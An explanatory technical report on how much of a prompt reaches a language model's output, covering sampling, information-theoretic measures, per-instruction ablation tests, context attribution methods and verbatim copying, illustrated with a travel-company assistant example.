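# How Much of a Prompt Reaches a Language Model's Output

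## What it means for part of a prompt to reach the output

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer in conversation. The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to write: standing instructions from the operator who runs the service, the user's messages, and any documents or data that come with them. The output is the text the model writes in response. Some outputs quote the prompt at length and others are a single word, and a reader often can't tell from the output alone which parts of the prompt affected it. Operators want to know whether their instructions work, and users want to know whether an answer is based on the documents they supplied.

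### From prompt to text

Software first splits the prompt into tokens. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines a token as an atomic unit of text, such as a word or a piece of a word. A common English word is usually one token, while a booking number is usually several.

A model's context window is the limited number of tokens it can draw on at a time. According to *Context windows*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, everything in a request counts toward the limit, including attached documents and images, and so does the model's reply. Anthropic's larger windows hold a million tokens. A model may still fail to use text that fits in the window, since accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. ChatGPT also truncates conversations that grow too long, so some text never reaches the model, and OpenAI warns that users may not be aware of this.

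The prompt is a list of messages, each with a role. In OpenAI's scheme, "system" messages come from OpenAI itself, "developer" messages from the business that built the application, "user" messages from the person typing, and "tool" messages from programs such as a web search. The user role is also a catch-all for data. This report follows most of the field in using "system prompt" for the operator's standing instructions, which are OpenAI's developer message. When instructions conflict, the developer's take priority over the user's, while quoted text and tool results have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company's production models do not yet fully match this intended behaviour.

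What the network computes from all this is a list of probabilities, one for each token that could come next. Software draws a token from the list, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write the probability of a whole response $R$, given a context $C$ and a query $Q$, as a product over its tokens:

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

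Each token of the reply becomes input for the tokens after it, so part of the prompt can affect the rest of the reply by influencing its opening words.

The drawing step is called sampling, and its main setting is temperature. The network gives each candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, and software divides the scores by the temperature $T$ before it turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

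If a reply can open with only two tokens, "Yes" with a score of 2 and "No" with a score of 1, then "Yes" has a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1. That probability rises to 0.88 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.62 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. Real Python, a site of programming tutorials, reports that Anthropic's interface rejects every temperature except 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

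Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee that a model will give the same output each time it gets the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment that ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The outputs differed because the load on the server varied. A busy server processes requests in larger batches, the batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the sums differ slightly. When the engineers kept the order of addition the same for every batch size, all thousand texts were identical. Without such a fix, if someone deletes a sentence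 from a prompt, runs it once more and gets a different answer, that is only weak evidence that the deletion caused the change.

Attention is the operation that lets a later token draw on an earlier one. Inside the network, every token position has a hidden state, which is a vector of numbers. At each layer, the network uses this state to compute three more vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update the newest position, it compares that position's query with the keys of all positions up to and including its own, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to sum the values. If a reply has got as far as "your booking number is", and the keys at the number in the prompt match the current query well, most of the weight goes to those positions, and the number's content enters the state from which the network computes the next token's probabilities. Some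 parts of the network specialise in this sort of copying. In the usual design, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the hidden states of a system prompt contain nothing about the user message that follows it.

### A complaint and two replies

Suppose a travel company runs a customer-service assistant. Its system prompt has three instructions: write in English, use at most 80 words, and do not mention the company's merger with a rival. A customer sends a 300-word complaint in English about a hotel, describing drilling from seven in the morning, a closed pool and an unhelpful receptionist. The customer gives the booking number, TK48213, pastes a line from the confirmation email, "Saver rate: no refund after booking," and ends with "Is this refundable? Answer yes or no."

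If the customer had left off "Answer yes or no", the assistant might have replied, "I'm sorry the building work spoiled your stay. Booking TK48213 is on our Saver rate, so we can't refund it." Any piece of the prompt can then have one of four outcomes.

- **Copied.** The booking number stands in the reply token for token.
- **Reworded.** The customer's account of the drilling has become "the building work", and the pasted line has become "we can't refund it".
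- **Acted on without appearing.** The same model with no word limit would have written three paragraphs. The limit shortened the reply, which nowhere refers to it.
- **Without effect.** Delete the receptionist from the complaint and the reply stays as it is.

With the last sentence restored, the reply is "No." The booking number and the drilling no longer appear. The pasted line, which was reworded in the earlier reply, still determines the answer but no longer appears in it. The 80-word limit strongly affected the earlier reply but has no effect here, because a one-word reply is under 80 words anyway. The word "no" occurs in the prompt, but the customer offered "yes" as well, so the match is almost no evidence of copying.

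The outcome for a piece of a prompt thus depends on the particular output and on how one divides the prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly work with sentences, but their definition allows anything from a word to a whole document. A complaint can matter as a whole even when most of its sentences do not matter individually.

### Influence, trace and adherence

The four outcomes are useful labels, but they conflate relations that don't always occur together. A piece of a prompt has *influence* if removing it changes the probabilities of the possible outputs. The definition uses probabilities because sampling is random, and several formal measures quantify the change. A piece leaves a *trace* if a reader who compares the prompt and output can see it in the output, either verbatim or reworded. *Adherence* means that the output follows an instruction in the prompt, and its measure is the probability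 that an output does so. It doesn't apply to pieces that give no instruction, such as a booking number.

Research on attribution, which traces a statement back to its sources, makes a distinction similar to the one between influence and trace. Contributive sources cause a model to generate a statement, while corroborative sources support or imply it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) made this distinction for training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied it to text in the prompt. Anyone can check from the texts alone whether a source supports a statement, and the 2023 paper points out that the answer would be the same if a different model had written the same words. Influence is specific to one model, and finding it requires running that model again.

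The instruction to write in English is the clearest case of adherence without influence. The complaint is in English, and the model would have answered in English anyway, so the instruction is followed but changes nothing. A reader couldn't tell from the reply that the instruction existed. The same is true of every instruction that repeats a default, which is OpenAI's word for what a model does when nobody has specified a preference.

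Published compliance rates measure how often a model does what an instruction says, whether or not the instruction caused it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked the work of coding agents, models that edit software on their own, against the instruction files that projects keep for them. Across 2,053 instructions, mean compliance was 59.8%. The agents followed 54.4% of the instructions in every commit (saved change to the code) where they applied, and 37.3% in none. Some of the instructions they always followed may describe what the agents would do anyway, and a count of compliant commits can't distinguish these from instructions that changed the agents' work.

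A better test is to request something the model would not do unprompted. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gave small language models the same questions under standard and non-standard instruction lines and kept the rest of the prompt fixed, so any systematic difference in behaviour had to come from the instruction line. The travel company could do the same by changing "English" to "Portuguese" and seeing whether the replies change.

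An instruction can just as easily influence a reply without being followed. Suppose the customer asks for an explanation and the reply runs to 95 words, which is over the limit, but would have run to 250 without the limit. The instruction more than halved the reply, but a reader couldn't tell that from the text, and a checker that records only pass or fail would count the instruction as ignored.

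An instruction can also affect parts of the output it doesn't mention. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, had Claude Opus 4.7 write a short function that returns the largest element of a list. Two of five samples used an explicit loop. When they added a line asking for three helper variables named `for_`, `while_` and `range_`, all five samples used an explicit loop, although the line concerned only names. Five samples with each prompt is a small number, but the example shows why checking only the names would miss part of the effect.

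A model's answer about whether part of a prompt affects its output can be wrong. When Zeng and colleagues asked Opus 4.7, it wrongly predicted that the added line would make no difference to its use of loops. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same mistake on a simple arithmetic problem. A short misleading statement in the prompt changed their answer from the correct 623 to 622, in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini, but both models answered that the edit would not change their result.

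An output can also contain a trace of an instruction that did not influence it. Suppose the customer instead writes that service has gone downhill since the merger, and the assistant replies that the merger has not affected its refund rules, exactly as it would have if the system prompt had never mentioned the merger. The word "merger" appears in both the system prompt and the reply, but it entered the reply because of the customer's message. The system prompt's instruction about the merger had no influence, and the reply violates it.

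Removing a factual passage can leave the answer unchanged, usually because the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation passage stating that a certain command works in version 1 of pandas, a data-analysis library. The passage supports the model's answer, but the answer may well stay the same without it, so methods that score passages by removal can put it near zero, along with irrelevant passages. To test how much training matters, Trinh and colleagues used four attribution methods to rank the same passages in a base model and in a copy they had trained further. For Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Repetition inside a prompt has a similar effect. If the customer gives the booking number twice,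 deleting either mention may change nothing, but deleting both removes the number from the reply.

Whether a reader can find a trace of part of the prompt also depends on how much of the generated text they see. Many current models write out their reasoning before the final answer. Claude Opus 5.5 always does this, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the interface omits the reasoning text by default. The model could copy TK48213 into its reasoning several times, and the customer would still see only "No." Unless otherwise specified, "output" below means the final answer.

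### Bits and entropy

There is a ceiling on what any reader could learn about the prompt from a reply of "No", and stating it takes a unit of information. One bit is the information in one answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The toss of a fair coin gives one bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives less on average, because most tosses only confirm what one would have guessed. Entropy is that average. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it is

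$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

which comes to 1 bit for the fair coin, 0.47 for the bent one and 0 for a coin with two heads.

A fair die has six equally likely faces and an entropy of $\log_2 6$, or about 2.58 bits. This is close to the average number of yes/no questions needed to identify a roll. One method is to ask whether the number is three or lower, then check the remaining three faces one at a time. Two of the six faces take two questions and the other four take three, an average of 2.67. Asking questions about many rolls together can bring the average per roll as close to 2.58 as desired. Loading the die makes it easier to guess and lowers the entropy. If it shows a six half the time and each other face one time in ten, the entropy is 2.16 bits.

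## Measuring the effect of a prompt on an output

Entropy measures how varied a model's replies are, but it doesn't separate the variety caused by different prompts from the variety caused by random sampling. Only the variety caused by the prompts carries information about them.

### Mutual information

Suppose the travel company collects all the refund questions that ask for a yes or no. Half come from customers on the Saver rate, who can't get a refund, and half from customers on a flexible rate, who can. If the assistant always answers correctly, half the replies are "Yes" and half are "No", so their entropy is 1 bit. The prompt determines the reply, so all of this entropy comes from differences between the prompts.

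Mutual information is the entropy of the outputs minus the entropy that remains for someone who knows the prompt. With $X$ for the prompt and $Y$ for the output,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X), \qquad H(Y \mid X) = \sum_x p(x)\, H(Y \mid X = x)$$

If the assistant is always correct, the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If it gives the wrong answer one time in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the answer remain after the prompt is known, the same as for the bent coin, and the mutual information falls to 0.53 bits.

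Entropy is never negative, so $I(X;Y)$ cannot exceed $H(Y)$. It equals $H(Y)$ when $H(Y \mid X)$ is zero, which means each prompt has only one possible reply. $I(X;Y)$ is zero when knowing the prompt doesn't help predict the reply. For an assistant that answers "No" to everyone, $H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$ is 0 − 0. If the assistant tosses a coin for each customer instead, the difference is 1 − 1, even though its replies vary as much as correct ones would.

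The formula is symmetric in $X$ and $Y$, so $H(X)$ is also an upper bound. *A Conditional Mutual Information Analysis of Response Variety in Language Models* (Cukier, 2026) derives both bounds for two phrases on either side of a fixed query. Given the query, the mutual information between the phrases cannot exceed the smaller of their entropies.

A deterministic model can still write replies that reveal little about the prompt. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) analyses an earlier step, from the task a user has in mind to the prompt the user writes. If the mutual information between task and prompt equals the entropy of the tasks, the prompt fully reveals the task. At intermediate values, different tasks can lead to the same prompt. Different prompts can likewise lead to the same reply. A reader can infer from a correct "No" that the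 customer is on the Saver rate, but thousands of different complaints would have produced the same word.

The two entropies are hard to compute for longer replies because there are too many possible texts to list. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, estimate $H(Y \mid X)$ by sampling. At each step of a reply, they compute the entropy of the next token, counting the end of the text as one of the options, and then add up these entropies. They prove that the average of this sum over many replies is the total entropy, including the uncertainty about length. In their experiments, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant generally lowered this entropy. Training can also lower $H(Y)$, so a drop in $H(Y \mid X)$ alone doesn't show whether mutual information rises.

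Estimating $H(Y)$ requires the probability of each response averaged over all prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) replaces that average with $p(y)$, the probability of the response after an empty prompt. It then averages $\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$ over prompt-response pairs from a dataset. For the small model SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct on the Tulu 3 dataset, the result was 78.2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). For a version further trained on Tulu 3 data, it was 112.4 nats. On another dataset, the same training lowered the result from 50.3 to 46.5 nats, so the measure depends on both the model and the dataset.

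The shortcut can also be badly wrong. Suppose the assistant that answers "No" to everyone would write "No" only once in 1,024 tries after an empty prompt, because it usually writes a greeting. Every user's prompt then makes "No" 1,024 times likelier, so the shortcut gives 10 bits, although the mutual information is zero.

Mutual information cannot measure the effect of a system prompt that never changes. A constant prompt has zero entropy, so its mutual information with the replies is zero even if it shapes every one of them. The company could measure the effect of the 80-word limit this way only by leaving the limit out of some requests. Mutual information is also an average over many prompts and replies, while a customer with a single reply usually wants to know about that reply.

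### Prompt value

For a single output $z$ and a prompt $p$, Pass (2026), in *The Value of a Prompt*, defines the value of the prompt, for a model that answers without thinking first, as

$$\text{value}(p; z) = \log_2 \frac{P(z \mid p)}{P(z)}$$

A value of $b$ bits means that the prompt multiplies the probability of $z$ by $2^b$. $P(z)$ is the probability of $z$ without the prompt. Both probabilities can be conditioned on the same fixed background, such as the rest of the prompt, so the formula also works for one piece of a prompt.

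Suppose the assistant would answer "No" with probability 0.24 without the pasted line "Saver rate: no refund after booking", and with probability 0.96 with it. The line makes "No" four times as likely, so its value for that answer is 2 bits. Its value for "Yes" is $\log_2(0.04/0.76)$, or about −4.2 bits. Negative values are common for misleading prompts, because models don't reliably ignore them.

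Since no probability is above 1, the value can't exceed $-\log_2 P(z)$, which is 2.06 bits for this "No". A prompt therefore can't have much value for an answer that was already fairly likely. Pass notes that a related score by Xie and colleagues divides the value by this maximum. The pasted line would score 0.97 out of a possible 1. The length of a prompt doesn't limit its value, and Pass points out that a single trigger token can raise the log probability of a long output by hundreds of bits.

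The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given text. Pass replaces the computer with a language model and the program with the random bits used in sampling. The shortest string of bits that makes the model write $z$ is less than 2 bits longer than $-\log_2 P(z \mid p)$. The value of a prompt is therefore roughly the number of bits it saves in specifying the output. One computes it by adding up the log-ratios of the token probabilities along $z$, including the end of the text.

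If the model writes a reasoning trace before it answers, the calculation has to change. The probability of $z$ now depends on a long random trace. A hint may also help mainly by shortening the trace, which a comparison of final probabilities would miss. Pass therefore adds a charge for thinking. For a context $y$ and a trace $H$, let $H_{\le t}$ be its first $t$ tokens and $\kappa(t)$ the cost of a run that stops thinking there. The difficulty of $z$ on that trace is

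$$\min_t \left\{ -\log_2 P(z \mid y, H_{\le t}) + \log_2 \kappa(t) \right\}$$

Pass takes the median over many traces, both with and without the prompt in the context. The value of the prompt is the median without it minus the median with it. A mean of the output probabilities, by contrast, could depend heavily on one trace in a billion that happened to contain the decisive idea.

This version can be read in terms of money. If a model stops thinking at some point and then writes $z$ with probability $g$, it needs $1/g$ attempts on average, at a total cost of $\kappa(t)/g$. The difficulty is the base-two logarithm of the lowest such cost. Suppose the cheapest way to get a particular answer without a hint costs 800 token units per attempt and works half the time, for an average total of 1,600 units. With the hint, an attempt costs 160 units and works 80% of the time, for an average total of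 200. If these are the typical costs, the hint cuts the cost to an eighth and is worth 3 bits. Comparing only the probabilities, 0.8 and 0.5, would give 0.68 bits.

Pass tested this on twelve school mathematics problems with a small reasoning model, using the first step of a correct solution as the prompt and sampling 64 traces with it and 64 without. In six problems, the step had positive value at all three points Pass marked in the distribution of traces (the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles). In five of those six, the step made the right answer less likely if the model had to answer at once, but it reduced the thinking the model needed to reach a good probability of answering correctly. The simple formula would have given the step a negative value in those five. In the other six problems, the effect was harmful, negligible or mixed, even though the step was correct. Pass describes the twelve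 problems as only an illustration, but they are enough to show that the simple formula is unreliable for models that reason before answering.

In a preliminary comparison, the same step had much less effect in the user's message than at the start of the model's own reasoning.

Pass also gives a counterexample to prompt value. Suppose a model can prove a conjecture without help. Someone writes a prompt that supplies a random string, and defines the output as the proof followed by that string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a string of 20 random tokens carries about 332 bits. Prompt value credits the prompt with nearly all of them, although the prompt contributed nothing to the mathematics.

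Pass answers that the formula correctly measures the prompt's effect on whatever output one declares, so one must choose the output carefully. If a program can check proofs, one can take its verdict as the output, and the padding no longer affects the measurement. For other texts, Pass suggests having a model rewrite the output so that only the meaning survives, but leaves the details to future work.

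Ordinary replies have the same problem to a lesser degree. If the assistant's reply quotes TK48213, and the model would otherwise have guessed the five digits at random, supplying them adds 16.6 bits of prompt value, while the line that decides the refund adds 2 bits. Prompt value measures how hard the words would have been to produce without the prompt, which can be very different from how much they matter to the customer.

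### Testing one instruction at a time

Operators usually have a narrower question, which is whether a particular instruction works. Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, answers it with two numbers, in a study of instructions that persist after a user has withdrawn them. Each instruction $C$ in a prompt $S$ has a checker, a program that decides whether an output satisfies it. Adherence is the probability of passing, and the incremental effect is the part of it that disappears when neutral text takes the instruction's place:

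$$A_C = P(\text{pass} \mid S), \qquad B_C = A_C - P(\text{pass} \mid S \ominus C)$$

In $S \ominus C$, a neutral placeholder of the same length replaces the instruction so that the rest of the prompt keeps its position.

Zhu counts adherence of at least 0.8 as high and treats an incremental effect within 0.2 of zero as no effect. Together, these cutoffs give five states. The last column uses invented pass rates to show how an 80-word limit could fall into each state.

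| State | Adherence | Incremental effect | Pass rate with and without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted | high | positive | 0.95 and 0.10 |
| Redundant | high | near zero | 0.95 and 0.93 |
| Underpowered | low | positive | 0.50 and 0.10 |
| Inert | low | near zero | 0.10 and 0.08 |
| Adverse | any | negative | 0.60 and 0.90 |

The same instruction can be in different states for different requests. The word limit is probably adopted when customers ask for an explanation and redundant when they ask a yes-or-no question. An instruction not to mention the merger would be adverse if naming the merger in the prompt made the assistant mention it more often.

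Each state also needs a different repair. Zhu's system strengthens an underpowered instruction, for instance by adding a short example of what it requires. It rewrites an inert instruction as a command or repeats it at the end of the prompt. If an instruction is adverse, the system undoes its last rewrite.

Because sampling is random, each diagnosis takes repeated runs. Each round of Zhu's procedure samples one output with the instruction and one with the placeholder, then updates the estimates. The procedure stops when confidence in both classifications reaches 80% or after 30 rounds, and it reports any remaining uncertainty. In the worst simulated case, it identified the correct state 71% of the time.

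Zhu also ran the test on 60 placebo instructions, administrative sentences that should have no effect on code. Half were tested in a setting where the checker almost always failed, and their measured effect was always zero. For the other half, the average effect was also close to zero, but with ten pairs of runs the 95th percentile of the effect's absolute size was 0.2, exactly the edge of the band, and the largest was 0.3. So at that sample size, an instruction that does nothing can reach the edge of the band by chance, and occasionally exceed it.

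Replacing an instruction with neutral text can give a different result from deleting it. Zhu diagnosed ten instructions both ways, and the results matched for six. That is a kappa of 0.000, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ten instructions are too few to show how often the methods disagree or which is more accurate, but anyone who reports an ablation should state which one they used. Deletion shortens the prompt, shifts everything after the gap, and can change what the remaining sentences mean. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. A placeholder keeps the positions fixed but doesn't prevent this change in meaning.

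$B_C$ misses several kinds of influence even when the estimate is accurate. It covers only what the instruction's own checker tests, and Zhu makes no claim about the rest of the output. If the model would satisfy an instruction more than 80% of the time without being told to, the instruction's incremental effect must be below 0.2, so it can't count as adopted.

Removing instructions one at a time to measure their effect can be misleading when a prompt contains duplicates. If the system prompt states the word limit in two places, removing either one alone may not change the length of the replies. Both instructions can then look redundant, and an operator who deletes both on that evidence will get long replies.

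Zhu's experiments used Python programming tasks with prompts in Chinese, and mostly one small model, Qwen3-8B. The two formulas apply in other settings, but the thresholds and error rates may not. The formulas require a checker, which is easy to write for a word limit but hard for "be polite".

### Attributing an answer to passages

Most of the text in a long prompt is material for the answer, with no instruction to check. Attribution methods give each passage a score for its effect on a particular response $R$. The simplest is leave-one-out, which removes one passage $s_i$ from the context $C$ and measures how much less likely the same response becomes:

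$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

$Q$ is the user's query. With base-two logarithms, this is the simple form of prompt value, where the passage is the prompt and everything else is fixed background. In the example above, the pasted line scores 2 bits for the answer "No".

Leave-one-out on a context of 100 sentences takes 101 runs of the model, one with the full context and one for each sentence removed. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces the computation by reusing results for the text before the removed sentence, testing whole paragraphs before their individual sentences, and using a small model in place of a large one from the same family. Together, these methods made leave-one-out more than 300 times faster in the best case, and the results were closer to the exact scores than those of earlier attribution methods.

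ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many passages at once. It makes a number of random versions of the context, keeping each sentence with probability one half, and computes the probability $p$ of the original response under each version. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_d v_d$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight $w_i$ is the sentence's score. The left side uses a logarithm because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, while a linear formula can produce any number. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes small weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it is why 32 random versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

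Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summarization and question answering with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the response's probability fell. With 32 versions, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and the other methods they tried. Scores based on the model's attention weights came close on Llama but did poorly on Phi, so attention weights are not a reliable substitute for ablation.

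ContextCite can also miss the prompt's effect on a later sentence of the reply when that effect comes through an earlier one. If a document gives a birth year and the reply is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," ContextCite traces the first sentence to the document. It may find no source for the second, because the model can work out the age from the sentence it has just written.

#### When a fact appears twice

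Suppose the prompt contains the refund rule twice, once in the pasted line and once in a fare table supplied by the company. The probability of "No" is 0.96 with one or both copies and 0.24 with neither. Removing one copy doesn't change the probability, so leave-one-out gives each copy a score of zero, even though the answer depends on the rule.

ContextCite does better with two copies, because some of its random versions of the context lack both. In its formula, a single copy would get a weight of 4.33, and each of the two copies gets half of that. Each copy's weight shrinks quickly as more are added, because a copy matters only when all the others are missing. With five copies, each gets a sixteenth of 4.33, or 0.27, which LASSO may reduce to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their linear formula may fail when many sources contain the same information. They suggest testing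 its predictions on a few versions of the context that weren't used to fit it.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often long documents with charts and tables repeat a fact needed to answer a question. In one benchmark, 19.5% of questions had an exact copy of a needed fact outside the places the benchmark lists as its source. For financial reports, the share was 14 of 26. When such a copy existed and the researchers covered only the listed source, 76% to 94% of the correct answers remained correct, depending on the model. When they covered every copy they had found, 20% to 53% did. So for each of the four models, roughly half of the correct answers (41% to 56%) depended on a fact that would have seemed unnecessary under the usual test, which covers only the listed source. The results include only 25 to 32 questions per model, but the gap is large for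 all four.

The obvious remedy is to remove all copies of the fact together, if one can find them. Removing the copies found automatically had 78% of the effect of removing those identified by annotation. Even removing every copy shows only that the answer depends on the fact. As Yuan and colleagues point out, removing copies cannot show which one the model used.

Another remedy is to divide the credit using the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A passage's Shapley value is the amount it contributes when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the passages. With two copies of the refund rule, the first one added contributes 2 bits and the second contributes none, so each copy gets 1 bit. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which three AI agents all give the same perfect answer,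 worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent zero, while the Shapley value gives each 4.67. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports the same failure of leave-one-out for passages in a prompt.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents a defensible alternative to sharing credit, a method that credits a passage only with what the rest of the context can't supply. By design, exact copies get almost no credit. This helps someone who wants to delete one superfluous passage, but it would mislead a customer who wants to know whether the answer depends on the refund rule.

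#### When the model already knew

Knowledge from training, as in the pandas example, acts like a second copy of the pasted line that nobody can remove. If the model would answer "No" with probability 0.95 without the line and 0.96 with it, the line scores only 0.015 bits.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether attribution scores can separate passages a model already knew from new ones. For 1,987 cybersecurity questions, they wrote contexts that mixed three passages from documents used in the further training with three from documents left out of it. They then adapted the four methods from the ranking comparison, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, to label each passage as already known or new. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

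This failure may come partly from the adaptation, since none of the four methods was built to produce such labels. The more basic cause is that all four remove text, which leaves the model's own knowledge in place. The usual quality tests for attribution also remove text, so they can't detect the problem.

Trinh and colleagues propose testing the top-ranked passages both by keeping only those passages and by removing only those. For Qwen3-32B, keeping only the passage that ContextCite ranked highest recovered 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing that passage from the full context lost only 7%. The passage was often sufficient for a correct answer but rarely necessary, because the other passages could supply the same information.

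They also argue that a passage that supports the answer should keep its score even if the model would have given the same answer without it. That is reasonable if the score is meant to help users choose which evidence to check. As a measure of influence, though, a score near zero is correct in that case, because removing the passage would not change the answer. It would be a mistake to discard the passage as irrelevant because of its low score.

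### Choosing a measure

The travel company could use all of these measures, for different questions.

| Question | Measure | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| How much do replies depend on what customers write? | Mutual information | Many real prompts, with reply probabilities averaged over them |
| How much likelier did this line make this reply? | Prompt value | The reply's probability with and without the line, and sampled traces if the model thinks first |
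| Does the word limit work, and is it needed? | Adherence and incremental effect | A checker and repeated runs |
| Which sentences of a long complaint led to this reply? | ContextCite or leave-one-out | The reply's probability under many ablations |
| Does the answer depend on the refund rule being in the prompt? | Removal of every copy together | A search for copies |
| Does the refund rule support the answer? | A comparison of the two texts | No access to the model |

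Only Zhu's test and removing every copy can work from replies alone. The other ablation measures need a model that reports the probability of a text supplied to it. None of these measures detects whether the prompt's own words appear in the reply, so that requires a measure of text overlap.

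## Verbatim copying and where it fails

A reply that quotes the booking number TK48213 has to reproduce it exactly, because one wrong digit makes it a different booking. The number almost certainly did not occur in the model's training data, so the model must take it from the prompt. Ordinary writing also involves copying, since texts repeat names and phrases. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that about 60% of the tokens in a popular collection of training text had appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context.

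### Two ways to find the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from layers of the attention operation described earlier. Each layer runs several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. The best-known copying mechanism is the induction head. If the current token is A and an earlier A was followed by B, an induction head attends to that B and makes B more likely to come next.

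This usually takes two layers. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position's hidden state, so the state at B records that A came before it. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the new A matches that record, and the head retrieves B. Once B is in the reply, the same operation retrieves the token that followed B earlier, and copying continues.

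A standard test for induction heads uses a sequence of random tokens repeated once. The first half is unpredictable, but a model that copies well can predict all of the second half. Godey and Artzi count a head as an induction head if it gives, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence.

In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this approach context-based because it finds its place by matching the last few tokens. A position-based method would instead work out that the next token is, say, the eighth and retrieve the eighth token of the source.

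Suppose a model has to copy 01100111, treats each digit as one token, and finds its place by matching the last three digits. It has copied 0110011 and needs one more digit. The last three digits, 011, occur twice in the source. The first occurrence, at digits 1 to 3, is followed by 0, and the second, at digits 5 to 7, is followed by 1. The correct digit is 1, but matching three digits can't distinguish the two places. Matching four digits would work here, because 0011 occurs only once, but it would fail on a string with a longer repeat.

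The position-based method never confuses similar stretches, but the distance it must look back grows with the length of the string. If a string has $n$ tokens and $b$ tokens separate it from the copy, every copied token is $n + b$ positions after its source. With three separating tokens, the distance is 11 for the eight-digit string and 803 for a string of 800 digits.

Most current models encode positions with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by angles proportional to its position. How well a query and key match therefore depends on the distance between them. This makes it easy for an attention head to look back a fixed distance, such as 11 positions, but hard to look back a distance that depends on the string.

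Wen and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can't copy every binary string of up to five tokens if its position encoding is shift-invariant, meaning that attention depends on the distance between two tokens but not on where the pair appears in the text. RoPE and several common alternatives have this property.

Copying by position becomes possible with two layers. Wen and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer with RoPE that copies every binary string up to a maximum length. It computes information about each token's position, then uses this information to align the copy with the source. The maximum length grows in proportion to $\rho^2 / \log \rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest magnitude allowed for the vector of all the model's parameters. Large models have many more than two layers, so this theorem does not explain why they fail. Wen and colleagues attribute the failures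 to what models learn in training.

### Repetitive strings

Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus in June 2026. In the binary-copy task, the models had to reproduce strings of 128 to 4,095 tokens made from two symbols. Some strings were random sequences with 95% of one symbol and 5% of the other. Others were built by repeatedly joining two copies of the current string with a random digit between them, which might give 0, then 010, then 0101010, then 010101000101010.

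The second task resembles ordinary office work. The models received 200 to 500 comma-separated readings from a simulated signal, such as a pendulum or a sawtooth wave, and had to rewrite them as a Python list. The readings repeated with a period of 2 to 10.

A copy counted as correct only if the whole sequence matched, ignoring formatting. All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, although every input fitted easily in their context windows. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%.

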